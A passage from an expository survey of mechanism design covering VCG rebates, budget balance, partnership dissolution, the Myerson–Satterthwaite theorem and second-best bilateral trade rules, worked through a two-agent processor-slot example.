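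Dividing the 8 equally would remove the incentive to bid honestly. Each bidder would get a third of the second-highest bid, so the bidder with valuation 8 could increase its share by bidding 9.9. A rebate preserves honesty only if it does not depend on the recipient's own bid.

Bailey (1997) and Cavallo (2006) proposed rebates that meet this condition. Each of the n agents receives 1/n of the smallest revenue that VCG could collect given the others' bids. For a single item, the rebate is the second-highest of the others' bids, divided by n.

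| Bid | Others' bids | Rebate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 and 4 | 4/3 |
| 8 | 10 and 4 | 4/3 |
| 4 | 10 and 8 | 8/3 |

The rebates add up to 16/3, and the remaining 8/3 of the original 8 is wasted. In general, the waste is 2/n times the gap between the second- and third-highest bids. With ten bidders and the same top three bids, it would be only 0.8. Some waste is unavoidable, since the single-item auction also fails the balance test.

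Moulin (2009) and Guo and Conitzer (2009) looked for the rules that guarantee returning the largest share of the revenue in the worst case. With four bidders, Cavallo's rule returns only half the revenue if the two lowest bids are zero. An alternative gives each bidder 2/7 of the second-highest bid among the others, minus 1/7 of the third-highest. It always returns at least 4/7 of the revenue, which is the best possible guarantee. The improvement is larger with ten bidders, where the best guarantee is about 98%, compared with 80% for Cavallo's rule. For some bids, however, Cavallo's rule returns more. With bids of 10, 8, 4 and 2, it returns 6, while the four-bidder alternative returns about 5.4.

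### Rules found by machines

If the distribution of valuations is known, it makes sense to maximize the average rebate instead of the worst-case rebate. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write rebate rules as short programs and improve them over many rounds. Four bidders with uniform valuations competed for two identical items, a setting in which VCG collects 0.8 on average.

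| Source of the rule | Average amount returned | Approximate share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cavallo's rule | 0.4935 | 62% |
| Language model | 0.5838 | 73% |
| Language model imitating a neural network | 0.5917 | 74% |
| Neural network | 0.6254 | 78% |

A rebate program written by a language model may well pay out more money than the auction collects, so Liu and colleagues corrected every rule before scoring it. For each bidder, they calculated the reduction needed to avoid a deficit at every bid that bidder could have made, and subtracted the largest reduction from the bidder's rebate. The corrected rule never runs a deficit, however bad the original program was, and it is truthful because a bidder's rebate still doesn't depend on their own bid. The language model's rules returned less money than the neural network's, but people can read them. The model also produced Cavallo's rule during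 the search, though it may have reproduced it from its training data.

For shared projects, such as a bridge that everyone can use once it exists, the waste depends on the sum of all valuations, and good rebates are much harder to find. Guo (2023), in *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained small neural networks to set the payments and used an exact optimization method to find the valuations for which they performed worst. This approach produced optimal rules for up to five agents. It also showed that earlier studies, which had only sampled possible worst cases, had greatly overstated how well their rules performed.

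For large groups, the best known guarantee for arbitrary valuations used to approach only half of the first-best welfare. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, 2026) constructs a rule whose guarantee approaches 100%. Perfect rebates would require each agent's payment to depend on how far the group's total valuation falls short of the project's cost, but that total includes the agent's own report. The rule replaces that report with each of the other agents' reports in turn and averages the results. It then estimates the error of this average in the same way, then the error of that correction, and so on. After m rounds, the remaining error is at most the average report divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, plus a small error from leaving out each agent's own report. A small surcharge prevents a deficit.

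The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m grows without limit but very slowly, so the guarantee becomes informative only with thousands of agents. The rule also doesn't ensure that everyone wants to take part. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the construction and a first proof, which was unreadable for humans. Guo then reworked the proof in more than twenty passes and checked every line.

In *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, Odahara (2026) achieves exact balance by leaving bidders uncertain about the payment rule. Suppose bidders 1, 2 and 3 bid 9, 6 and 1 in a second-price auction. The organizer announces two rules in advance and, after the bidding, chooses one without looking at the bids. Under rule A, bidder 1 pays 6 and the other two receive 3 each. Under rule B, nobody pays or receives anything. Both rules balance. If each bidder judges the auction by whichever rule is worse for it, bidder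 1 assumes it will pay 6 and the others assume they will pay and receive nothing, as in the original auction.

This solution relies heavily on that pessimism. If bidder 2 is sure that it will lose, it can raise its bid to 8, which increases its rebate under rule A from 3 to 4 and costs it nothing under rule B. Any bidder who thinks rule A might be used would want to do this. Odahara proves that if the bidders know the exact probability of each rule, and every probability is positive, the method works only for auctions that already balance. The method is therefore hard to recommend for agents who play repeatedly and can learn how often the organizer uses each rule.

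### When an inefficient rule is better

All of these rebate schemes give the item to the agent who values it most. But the agents care about what they have left after payments, and a slightly inefficient rule that keeps all the money in the group can leave them with more.

We can balance the payments by choosing one agent at random before the bidding, excluding it from the auction, and giving it whatever the winner pays. Faltings (2005) and Moulin (2009) proposed mechanisms of this kind. With valuations of 10, 8 and 4, the item goes to the agent with valuation 10 two times out of three, and otherwise to the agent with valuation 8. The group gets 9.33 on average, compared with 7.33 under VCG with Cavallo's rebates. With n agents, the expected loss is 1/n times the gap between the two highest valuations. If valuations are independent and uniform, this loss is on average half of what Cavallo's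 rule wastes.

With only two agents, VCG does even worse, because there is no third bid on which to base a rebate. If both valuations are uniform on [0,1], the winner's valuation averages 2/3 and its payment averages 1/3, which leaves the agents with 1/3 on average. They would get 1/2 by ignoring the bids and always giving the item to the same agent. Giving one agent the item by default and letting the other buy it for 0.5 raises this to 5/8, the same welfare as the fixed price of 0.5 that we considered for the slot.

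Drexl and Kleiner (2015), in *Optimal private good allocation*, proved that this also holds beyond the uniform distribution. They considered deterministic, dominant-strategy, two-agent rules that never run a deficit or leave anyone worse off. They also assumed increasing hazard rates, which means roughly that as x rises, an agent whose valuation is at least x becomes more likely to have one close to x. Under these assumptions, the best rule is either an option like this one or a posted price, at which the item changes hands only if both agents agree, and both rules balance exactly. Every efficient rule is worse than always giving the item to the agent with the higher average valuation. In their simulations, the best simple rule achieved about 92% of first-best welfare on average and never less than 75%.

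The assumption about hazard rates matters. Drexl and Kleiner give an example in which valuations above 0.5 are much rarer than those below. A rule that burns some money when a high valuation occurs then beats the best posted price, because it rarely burns any and, when it does, the item often goes to someone who values it more.

If one of the two agents already owns the item, as with the processor slot, a posted price is the best deterministic rule for any distribution of valuations, even without that assumption. Only randomized rules can gain from burning money, as explained in the section on worst-case guarantees.

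## Participation, timing and initial ownership

Efficient trade of the processor slot needs a subsidy of 1/6 because every type of buyer and seller must be willing to take part. If the agents cannot refuse to take part, they can cover this amount themselves. A mechanism can then be efficient, with payments that sum to exactly zero, and each agent does best on average by reporting honestly.

### Charging for the average effect

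VCG makes each agent bear the actual effect of its report on the others. The expected-externality mechanism instead uses the average effect, calculated from the prior. Kenneth Arrow proposed it in 1979, as did d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*.

In the slot example, a buyer who reports v gets the slot whenever the seller's cost is below v. This costs the seller v²/2 on average, so the buyer pays v²/2. A seller who reports c gives up the slot whenever the buyer's valuation is above c. This is worth (1 − c²)/2 to the buyer on average, so the seller receives (1 − c²)/2.

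The buyer's charge depends only on v and the seller's reward only on c. The seller can therefore collect the buyer's charge, and the buyer can fund the seller's reward, without any effect on either agent's incentives. That balances the budget. The seller also pays the buyer a fixed 1/4, so that both agents bear the 1/6 shortfall equally. Altogether, the buyer pays the seller

1/4 + (v² − c²)/2,

whether or not the slot changes hands. With c = 0.25 and v = 0.75, the buyer gets the slot and pays 0.5. With c = 0.6 and v = 0.4, the buyer pays 0.15 and gets nothing.

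A buyer who reports r gets the slot with probability r and expects to gain vr − r²/2 − 1/12. This gain is largest at r = v, so the buyer does best by reporting honestly, but only because it doesn't know c. If a buyer with v = 0.75 knew that c was 0.25, it would report just over 0.25 and pay about 0.25 instead of 0.5.

When d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet analyzed the problem without agents' beliefs about one another, they encountered the budget problem of the Groves schemes. They also found that the budget can balance once beliefs are included, if those beliefs meet a compatibility condition, as they do when valuations are independent. A later survey, *Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, by d'Aspremont, Cremer and Gérard-Varet, explains that we can nearly always build an efficient Bayesian mechanism by adding a Groves scheme to a second mechanism that only balances the budget.

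However, some agents expect to lose by taking part. An honest buyer with valuation v expects v²/2 − 1/12, and an honest seller with cost c expects (1 − c)²/2 − 1/12. Each amount is the agent's information rent minus half the shortfall. Buyers with valuations below about 0.41 and sellers with costs above about 0.59 would refuse to take part if they could. Myerson and Satterthwaite begin their paper by noting this defect.

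Changing the fixed payment only changes which types refuse to join. If the buyer bears the whole 1/6, every seller is willing to join, but buyers with valuations below 0.58 are not. Once some types stay away, the others have a reason to lie, because the payments are calculated on the assumption that everyone takes part. For example, if only buyers with valuations above 0.41 join the 1/12 version, a seller with a cost of 0.5 does best to claim a cost of about 0.84.

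### Signing before the valuations are known

Before the agents learn their valuations, each expects to earn a rent of 1/6 and pay a charge of 1/12, for a net gain of 1/12. Both would therefore agree to take part, and every worthwhile trade would then take place. Private information prevents efficient agreement only if the agents already have it when they negotiate. Two teams that will share a processor should therefore agree on the payment rule before either knows its workload, though they can decide later who gets the slot.

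Even partial information about its valuation can prevent a buyer from signing. A buyer who has learned only that its valuation is below 0.5 expects to lose 1/24 and won't sign.

The contract also has to bind agents who later regret it. About 65% of the time, at least one of the two agents will want to withdraw after learning its valuation. If they must decide before seeing each other's reports, a withdrawal penalty of 1/12 is enough to keep them in, because no type expects to lose more than that.

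Withdrawal after the reports is harder to prevent. If both valuations are close to 1 and the buyer's is slightly higher, the seller has to give up a slot worth almost 1 for about 0.25. An enforcer would need either to hold a deposit of about 0.75 from the seller or to have the power to transfer the slot. It must also be able to collect money from buyers who get nothing, but it does not need to know anyone's true valuation. Agents who expect to deal with each other again have a further reason to stay, which a later section discusses.

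### Shared ownership

Even if no one can enforce such a contract, it may be possible to change what the agents have if they refuse to participate. In the cases so far, a seller who refuses keeps the whole slot. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) considered partners who each own a share of an asset and want to transfer all of it to whoever values it most. A share of the slot could be a fraction of its running time.

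Suppose two partners own shares r₁ and r₂ and have independent, uniform valuations. Under the efficient rule, a partner with share r and valuation v gets the whole slot with probability v. By the rent formula, its expected payoff is K + v²/2, where K is a constant set by the payments. If it refuses to take part, it keeps a share worth rv. Its gain from taking part, K + v²/2 − rv, is smallest at v = r, where it equals K − r²/2, so each partner's K must be at least r²/2.

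The efficient rule produces 2/3 on average. The two v²/2 terms use up 1/6 each, which leaves 1/3 for the two constants. Everyone is willing to take part if r₁²/2 + r₂²/2 is at most 1/3, or

r₁² + r₂² ≤ 2/3.

Any split in which each partner owns between about 21% and 79% meets this condition. Equal shares require 1/4, which is less than the 1/3 available. Sole ownership requires 1/2, so there is again a deficit of 1/6.

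Shared ownership helps because the partner most reluctant to participate is now one that expects to end up, on average, with the share it already has, rather than one with an extreme valuation. Cramton and colleagues point out that this partner has no reason to overstate or understate its valuation, because it expects to be neither a buyer nor a seller on average. The mechanism therefore doesn't have to pay it to be honest.

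For n partners whose valuations come from the same distribution F, with density positive between a and b, let G(u) = F(u)ⁿ⁻¹. This is the probability that a partner with valuation u has the highest valuation. Partner i's most reluctant type vᵢ* is the one for which G(vᵢ*) = rᵢ. Efficient dissolution is possible exactly when

Σᵢ [ ∫ (1 − F(u))·u dG(u) − ∫ F(u)·u dG(u) ] ≥ 0,

where the first integral runs from vᵢ* to b and the second from a to vᵢ*. Equal shares pass this test for every such distribution, and sole ownership always fails it. With uniform valuations, 58% of all possible divisions pass with two partners, 93% with four and 99% with six. The largest share that any partner can hold rises from 79% with two partners to 88% with 200.

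Equal partners can use an auction that William Samuelson proposed in 1985. The higher bidder gets the slot and pays the other partner half of the average bid. With uniform valuations, a partner with valuation v bids 2v/3 + 1/6 in equilibrium. If the valuations are 0.75 and 0.25, the bids are 0.67 and 0.33, and the winner pays 0.25. Each partner is 0.125 better off than with half the slot.

Partners with valuations above 0.5 will probably buy, so they bid less than their valuation, and partners with valuations below 0.5 will probably sell, so they bid more than theirs. But because both follow the same rule, the one with the higher valuation always makes the higher bid, so these distorted bids don't prevent mutually beneficial trades as they do between a buyer and a seller.

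The auction's rules don't depend on the partners' actual shares, so a partner with more than 57.7% may refuse to join. A payment before the bidding can solve this. With a 70–30 split, the partner with 30% can pay the other 0.1, and then they bid as equals. Cramton and colleagues were disappointed that the right payment depends on the distribution of valuations, which the designer probably knows less well than the partners do.

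Many partnership contracts use a different rule, under which one partner names a price and the other decides whether to buy or sell at it. This rule is not efficient. With equal shares and uniform valuations, a partner who values the whole asset at 0.75 does best to name a price of 0.625. If the other partner values it at 0.7, they buy, and the asset goes to the partner who values it less.

The paper grew out of a plan by the US Federal Communications Commission to award cellular telephone licenses by lottery. Before the draw, each of n applicants in effect owns 1/n of a license, so they can allocate it efficiently among themselves. Once the winner becomes sole owner, no resale procedure is fully efficient, so the applicants would do better to bargain before the lottery.

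### Which defaults allow efficient bargaining

Equal shares work for partners whose valuations have the same distribution. In *A simple status quo that ensures participation (with application to efficient bargaining)*, Segal and Whinston (2011) found a general rule for other cases. If bargaining fails, the outcome is drawn at random, with the same probabilities as under the efficient mechanism.

Adding fixed payments to a balanced, truthful mechanism can make each agent's transfers average zero. An agent that ignores its true valuation and reports one drawn at random from its own prior then faces the same odds as under the random default and pays nothing on average. Reporting truthfully is at least as good as this random report, and therefore at least as good as the default, so every type is willing to take part.

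In the earlier example, where the buyer's value ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, trade was efficient seven times out of eight but needed a subsidy of 0.27. If the buyer instead starts with a 7/8 share of the slot, or a 7/8 chance of getting all of it, no subsidy is needed.

*Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* (Segal and Whinston, 2016) also identifies defaults that make efficient bargaining impossible. The argument relies on "efficient opt-out types", for whom the default is efficient whatever the others' valuations are, such as a seller with a cost of 1 or a buyer with a valuation of 0. Such a type creates no surplus by joining, so it won't pay to join. If every agent has such a type and no agent's default depends on the others, the mechanism has to give each agent its full marginal contribution to the surplus. These contributions usually add up to more than the surplus, as with VCG.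 When two partners own half each, neither has an opt-out type, because efficiency always requires one of them to get everything.

The same argument suggests why some real partnerships are hard to dissolve. In *Value of the Status Quo and Efficient Partnership Dissolution*, Agastya and Birulin (2018) allowed an asset's value to depend on how the partners share it, so staying together may be the best outcome. They found that, under mild conditions, no partnership can be dissolved efficiently. When those conditions fail, a very unequal partnership can be dissolved efficiently, but an equal one still cannot. Equal shares also help less when one partner's information affects what the asset is worth to the other. Moldovanu reports in *How to Dissolve a Partnership* that asymmetric information then becomes a major obstacle in itself.

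### A right to take and pay

A liability rule is a legal alternative to shares. Under this rule, one agent may take the slot without permission but must pay the owner fixed damages. With damages of 0.5 and uniform valuations, this is the option to buy from the previous section. Expected welfare is then 5/8 even without bargaining, compared with a first best of 2/3.

Segal and Whinston proved that, for two agents, the subsidy needed for full efficiency is smallest when the damages equal the owner's average valuation. The subsidy then equals the welfare that the agents would lose without bargaining, which is 1/24 here instead of 1/6. A subsidy is still needed because both agents have opt-out types. For example, an owner whose valuation is exactly 0.5 is an opt-out type, because the other agent then takes the slot exactly when that is efficient.

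Damages of 0.5 are also best in the uniform case without a subsidy. For other distributions, the best damages can differ slightly from the owner's average valuation. In one computed example, they were 0.516 when the average was 0.5.

However, a liability rule close to full ownership is worse than full ownership. If damages are 0.99, the other agent will hardly ever take the slot, but it gains the option to do so, and the owner may receive 0.99 for a slot it values less. Both can therefore demand more in bargaining, while the default allocation hardly improves. By contrast, when agents own shares, any move towards a split that permits efficient trade increases the gains that bargaining can achieve.

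When a firm's pollution harms several people, the subsidy is smallest if the total damages equal the total expected harm and all go to a single victim. This limits the victims' combined power to hold out, but it would be hard to defend as compensation.

### Trading several assets

With more than one asset, dividing ownership can prevent efficient trade instead of enabling it. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two agents and two assets. Each agent privately knows how much it values each asset separately and the two together. The assets are complements if the pair is worth more than the sum of the separate values, and substitutes if it is worth less. In the table, "possible" means that efficient trade can be achieved for some distributions of valuations, and "impossible" means that it cannot be achieved for any distribution in the paper's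 model.

| Assets | One agent owns both | Each agent owns one |
|---|---|---|
| Different, complements | Impossible | Possible |
| Different, substitutes | Possible | Impossible |
| Identical, complements | Impossible | Possible |
| Identical, substitutes | Impossible | Possible |

If one agent owns both of two complementary objects, an efficient allocation never splits the pair, so the agents are in effect trading a single object and the original theorem applies. Suppose instead that each agent owns one of the objects, worth at most 1 on its own, and that the pair is worth between 3 and 4 to either agent. An agent who refuses to trade then gets at most 1, and the eventual owner of the pair can pay the other agent more than that, even after accounting for information rents.

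With different substitutes, dispersed ownership fails because of agents who value their own asset as highly as possible and have no use for the other one. Such an agent should always keep its asset, so it is an opt-out type. The result depends on these types being possible, because if both agents were certain to prefer the other's asset, they could swap. Identical assets rule these types out, because an agent who values its own unit highly also values the other unit highly.

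The most surprising result is that trade can be efficient when one agent owns two different substitutes. But this requires that owning both assets can be worse than owning one, as with patents that carry maintenance fees, and Figueroa and Skreta acknowledge that the result disappears if the owner can discard the unwanted asset for free. I would therefore not read it as a general argument for concentrated ownership.

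### Who sets the default

A sole owner has no reason to give away half of the slot just because equal partners bargain better, so to create shared ownership, someone must either pay the owner or have the power to overrule it.

A side payment can lead to an efficient outcome if it is made before the agents learn their valuations. At that stage, the owner can sell the other agent a half share of the slot for 1/4. Once they learn their valuations, the two can hold the partnership auction, which is worth 1/3 to each on average. The owner then expects 7/12, compared with 1/2 from keeping the slot, and the other agent expects 1/12 instead of nothing. These are the same gains as under the expected-externality contract, but the early sale is easier to enforce because a court only has to protect the half share and doesn't have to hold anyone to a bargain that they expect to lose from.

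Selling a half share no longer solves the problem once the agents know their valuations. The sale is then another voluntary procedure that starts from sole ownership, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it. At that stage, only an outside authority can change the default.

Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, considered the case where this authority is a legislature. In his example, a factory pollutes a town. If the factory has the right to pollute freely, the residents must pay it to stop, so they understate the harm. If every resident can veto pollution, the factory must pay them, so they overstate it. Neeman proposed giving the factory the right to produce up to an intermediate level and letting residents refuse anything above it. Residents then have incentives both to understate and to overstate the harm. These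 incentives counteract each other, and at a suitable level efficient bargaining can become possible.

One objection is that legislators don't know the preferences and beliefs that determine the right level, and can't reassess them for every factory. Neeman replied that when any level works, a range of levels usually does, so a law needs to distinguish only a few broad classes of cases. For the slot, any split between 21% and 79% works, which supports this reply. But the reply doesn't help if the authority favors one side or if no level works.

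For cases where no level works, Neeman suggested compulsory arbitration, with rights chosen to keep the necessary coercion small. With a 90–10 split of the slot, for example, each partner's most reluctant type would lose less than 0.04 under efficient arbitration. An authority that can compel participation could also impose the expected-externality mechanism on a sole owner, but the most reluctant types would then lose more than twice as much.

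None of these calculations includes what owners do beforehand. Segal and Whinston note that most economic research on property rights is about how those rights affect earlier investment, and assumes that later bargaining is efficient. An owner who expects an authority to reassign half of a processor will probably spend less on building it.

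## The best mechanism when the distributions are known

Some worthwhile deals must fail if both agents already know their valuations, either can refuse to take part, and nobody offers a subsidy. The second-best mechanism is the one that loses the least value. In the slot example, it rules out every deal worth less than 0.25 and keeps 84% of the possible gains from trade.

### Choosing which deals to give up

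A trading rule q produces expected gains of E{ q·(v − c) }. Let w be the virtual surplus of a deal, the buyer's virtual value minus the seller's. As we saw earlier, truthful and voluntary payments exist only if E{ q·w } is at least zero.

To maximize the gains under this constraint, Myerson and Satterthwaite put a price λ on each unit of virtual surplus and form the Lagrangian

E{ q·[ (v − c) + λw ] }.

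This expression is largest if q is 1 for every pair of valuations that makes the square bracket positive, and 0 for every other pair. Dividing the bracket by 1 + λ and writing α for λ/(1 + λ), we find that the slot should change hands when

v − α(1 − F₂(v))/f₂(v) ≥ c + αF₁(c)/f₁(c).

Each side is a valuation with only a fraction α of the usual adjustment for rents. With α = 0, this is the efficient rule, which needs a subsidy. With α = 1, only deals whose surplus covers their own rents take place, and money is left over. Raising α removes deals, so the best α is the smallest one that satisfies the budget constraint. This solution works if both virtual values increase with the valuation. Otherwise, eager types might trade less often than reluctant ones and have a reason to lie, so the designer has to treat some neighbouring types alike.

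For the slot, the condition becomes v − c ≥ α/(1 + α), so trade requires a gap of at least g = α/(1 + α) between the valuations. Among all pairs with a gap of at least g, the average gap is a third of the way from g to 1, or (1 + 2g)/3. We already know that this average must be at least 1/2, so the smallest feasible g is 1/4, which makes α equal to 1/3.

Trade then takes place with probability 9/32. Multiplying by the average gap of 1/2 gives expected gains of 9/64, or about 0.141, compared with 1/6 in the first best. Expected social welfare is 96% of the first-best level. The mechanism prevents 44% of worthwhile deals, but these are worth only 0.12 on average.

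The price λ also measures how much a small outside subsidy would raise the gains from trade. Here λ is 1/2, so the first cent would raise them by half a cent. Each further cent would add less, and the full subsidy of 1/6 would add only 0.026.

### Can looser rules do better?

Liu and colleagues show that, for any priors, the second best is the same whether payments must balance on every deal or only on average. Delay doesn't help either if both agents discount the future at the same rate, because trading later is then equivalent to trading now with a lower probability, as Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) explain in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*. The same limit therefore applies to long negotiations, and in the best mechanism the agents trade immediately or never.

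Manea and Maskin (2022), in *Withholding and Damage in Bayesian Trade Mechanisms*, found that deliberately burning money or destroying the item never helps, though for continuous valuations the result requires some conditions on virtual values. But damaging the item can help if the damage mainly hurts sellers with low valuations.

In a version of their example, a seller values a private plane at 0.4 or 3 and a buyer values it at 1 or 4, with equal probabilities. The best ordinary mechanism completes the deal between the 0.4 seller and the 1 buyer only five times out of six. Suppose the plane has a navigation device that only the 0.4 seller uses, and that without it the plane is worth nothing to this seller. If the designer removes the device, the 0.4 seller has less reason to pose as the 3 seller, because a seller who does so sometimes keeps the plane. Every worthwhile deal can then go through.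 The 0.4 seller always sells, so nobody ends up with a plane they value less.

### Splitting the difference in equilibrium

The split-the-difference game reaches the second best for the slot, even though both agents shade their offers. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson looked for offers that are best replies to each other.

Suppose the seller's ask rises in a straight line with its cost. From the buyer's point of view, asks are then spread evenly upwards from some lowest ask A. A buyer who bids b trades whenever the ask a is between A and b, so it chooses b to maximize

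∫ (v − (a + b)/2) da, with a running from A to b.

A buyer who bids slightly more gains v − b on each extra deal, but pays half the increase on every deal they would have made anyway. These effects cancel when v − b = (b − A)/2, so the best bid is 2v/3 + A/3. By the same reasoning, if bids are spread evenly up to a highest bid B, the seller's best ask is 2c/3 + B/3.

The lowest ask comes from a seller with cost 0, so A = B/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with valuation 1, so B = 2/3 + A/3. The solution is A = 1/4 and B = 3/4, which gives

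ask = 2c/3 + 1/4 and bid = 2v/3 + 1/12.

Buyers with valuations below 1/4 and sellers with costs above 3/4 never trade, so their exact offers don't matter. For everyone else, the bid is at least as high as the ask exactly when v − c is at least 1/4. As Myerson and Satterthwaite point out, no equilibrium of any other voluntary bargaining game has higher expected gains in this example.

With c = 0.25 and v = 0.75, the ask is 0.42, the bid is 0.58, and the price is 0.5. If v is 0.6 instead, the deal still goes through, at a price of 0.45. The deal at v = 0.6 failed earlier, when each agent shaded its offer assuming the other was honest.

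Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, studied agents who reason only a few steps ahead. A first-level agent assumes the other's offer is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In the slot example, this leads to the same offers as assuming the other agent is honest. Two such agents trade only if the gap is at least 1/2, and their expected gains are 1/12. Second-level agents, who expect to face a first-level agent, shade less than in equilibrium. Their expected gains are about 0.153, more than the second best. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because these agents are wrong about each other.

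### Worse equilibria

The split-the-difference game has many other equilibria. In one, the seller asks 1/2 if its cost is below that and 1 otherwise, while the buyer bids 1/2 if its valuation is above that and 0 otherwise. This works like a fixed price of 1/2. In another, the seller always asks 1 and the buyer always bids 0, so they never trade, and neither can gain by changing its offer alone.

Leininger, Linhart and Radner, in *The Sealed-Bid Mechanism for Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, found so many equilibria, ranging from second best to worthless, that they saw no theoretical basis for recommending the game. A later journal article, *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989), offered some hope that bargainers might in practice keep to the straight-line strategies.

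Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, proved that even the best equilibrium falls short of the second best for all but exceptional priors. Crawford therefore calls the result for uniform valuations a coincidence.

The straight-line equilibrium also requires the agents to walk away from deals they know are worthwhile. After seeing both offers, they can work out both valuations. With probability 7/32, as Ausubel and colleagues note, they discover a gain of less than 1/4 that they can't take under the rules. If they expect to reopen negotiations in such cases, they lose less from a failed first round, so they have a reason to shade their first offers more. The agents may also want different rules before making any offers, since with probability 7/16 at least one of them already knows that it can't trade.

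### A fixed price or a single offer

A fixed price avoids most of these problems. For the slot, a price p leads to trade with probability p(1 − p), and the average gain per deal is 1/2 whatever p is. The expected gains are therefore p(1 − p)/2, so the price of 1/2 considered earlier is the best one. It yields expected gains of 1/8, which is 89% of the second best. A price of 0.4 or 0.6 still yields 0.12, so a small error in the price reduces the gains only slightly.

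Fixed prices do almost as well in another case. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, considered exponential distributions, where higher valuations are increasingly rare. If the two distributions have the same mean, the best fixed price reaches about 74% of the first best and 86% of the second best. McAfee also observed that private information tends to eliminate the largest share of the gains when the seller's cost is likely to be high and there is little to gain from trade.

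Another simple rule lets the buyer make one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The seller accepts an offer p if its cost is below p, so the buyer expects to gain p(v − p) and does best by offering v/2. For a given v, the expected gains from trade are

∫ (v − c) dc = 3v²/8, with c running from 0 to v/2.

The average of this over v is again 1/8. But the buyer now gets two thirds of the gains, whereas a fixed price of 1/2 divides them equally. If the seller makes the offer instead, it asks for (1 + c)/2 and gets two thirds.

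The two rules lead to trade in different cases. With c = 0.1 and v = 0.4, the buyer offers 0.2 and the seller accepts, but the buyer would have refused a fixed price of 0.5. With c = 0.4 and v = 0.6, both would accept the fixed price, but the seller rejects the buyer's offer of 0.3.

Choosing who makes the offer by coin toss would again yield 1/8, split equally on average. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) reports that this rule achieves at least half of the second best for every prior.

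### When honesty must be a dominant strategy

Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, showed that a fixed price, or a lottery over fixed prices, is essentially the only option under three conditions. Each agent must do best by being honest whatever the other reports, payments must balance exactly, and trade must be voluntary ex post, not just at the interim stage.

For rules without lotteries, *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026) gives the main reason. As we saw with Groves payments, what the seller receives for a trade can't depend on the seller's report, and what the buyer pays can't depend on the buyer's. Strict balance makes these two payments equal, so the price can't depend on either report.

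A lottery over prices can be hard to recognize. Čopič and Ponsatí (2016), in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*, give an example in which the slot changes hands with probability v − c, at a price halfway between the reports. Honesty is a dominant strategy here, unlike under ordinary difference-splitting, because a seller who overstates its cost loses more from trading less often than it gains from the better price. The rule is equivalent to drawing a price at random between 0 and 1 and trading if both agents accept. The random price falls between c and v with probability v − c, and its average in that case is (c + v)/2. Čopič and Ponsatí prove that every rule meeting the requirements is equivalent to drawing a price at random in this way, without the technical conditions that Hagerty and Rogerson used.

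The random price yields expected gains of only 1/12 for the slot. When the priors are known, a random price can't yield more than the best fixed price, because its expected gains are an average of the expected gains at each price it can take.

A rule without lotteries can't beat the best fixed price, even if it may keep money. *Nearly Tight Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2025) shows why. The most eager buyer pays the lowest valuation at which a buyer ever trades, and the most eager seller receives the highest cost at which a seller ever trades. To avoid a deficit, the buyer's payment must be at least as high as the amount the seller receives, so a fixed price between the two allows all the same trades. However, in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, Schwartz and Wen (2018) found a rule that beats every fixed price by combining a budget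 surplus with partial trade.

### A broker who wants a profit

Suppose the agents can trade only through a broker who wants to make as much money as possible. The broker's expected profit is E{ q·w } minus the worst-off types' gains. To maximize it, the broker leaves those types with no gain and arranges exactly the deals with a positive virtual surplus, which is the earlier rule with α = 1.

The slot is now traded only if v exceeds c by at least 1/2. The broker charges the buyer c + 1/2 and pays the seller v − 1/2. With c = 0.1 and v = 0.8, the buyer pays 0.6, the seller receives 0.3, and the broker keeps 0.3. Neither agent can influence its own price, so honesty is a dominant strategy. The broker earns 1/24 on average, but total gains fall to 1/12, half of the first best. A broker who buys at a fixed price of 1/3 and sells at 2/3 earns almost as much, 1/27 on average, with total gains of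 2/27.

### What each rule needs to know

The gains in the table are expected values for the slot example, and the last column lists who has to know a prior for the rule to work as described.

| Rule | Total gains | Share of first best | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Who needs to know a prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the difference, best equilibrium | 0.141 | 84% | 0.070 | 0.070 | Both agents |
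| Fixed price of 1/2 | 0.125 | 75% | 0.063 | 0.063 | Whoever sets the price |
| Buyer's offer | 0.125 | 75% | 0.083 | 0.042 | The buyer |
| Seller's offer | 0.125 | 75% | 0.042 | 0.083 | The seller |
| Random price | 0.083 | 50% | 0.042 | 0.042 | Nobody |
| Profit-maximizing broker | 0.083 | 50% | 0.021 | 0.021 | The broker |

The rules of the split-the-difference game don't depend on the priors, but the agents need them to choose their offers. In the equivalent direct mechanism, the designer needs the priors instead, to write the minimum gap of 1/4 into the rules. The agents still have to trust that the designer used the right priors, because honesty is best only on average.

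With a fixed price, neither agent has a reason to lie, even if their beliefs are mistaken, and a designer who doesn't know the priors may be able to learn a good price from earlier deals, as a later section explains. The fixed price yields about 0.016 less per pair of agents than the second best. That seems a modest loss for avoiding bad equilibria that depend on what each agent expects of the other.

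## Worst-case guarantees

For the processor slot, the second best keeps 84% of the first-best gains from trade and the best fixed price keeps 75%, but these figures depend on the uniform priors. A designer who writes rules for many different pairs of agents also needs to know how badly a rule can do under unfavorable priors. The second best always achieves at least half of the first-best gains, and for some priors it achieves hardly more. This exact bound was not known until 2026. All the guarantees below assume independent valuations.

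### Why gains from trade are the harder target

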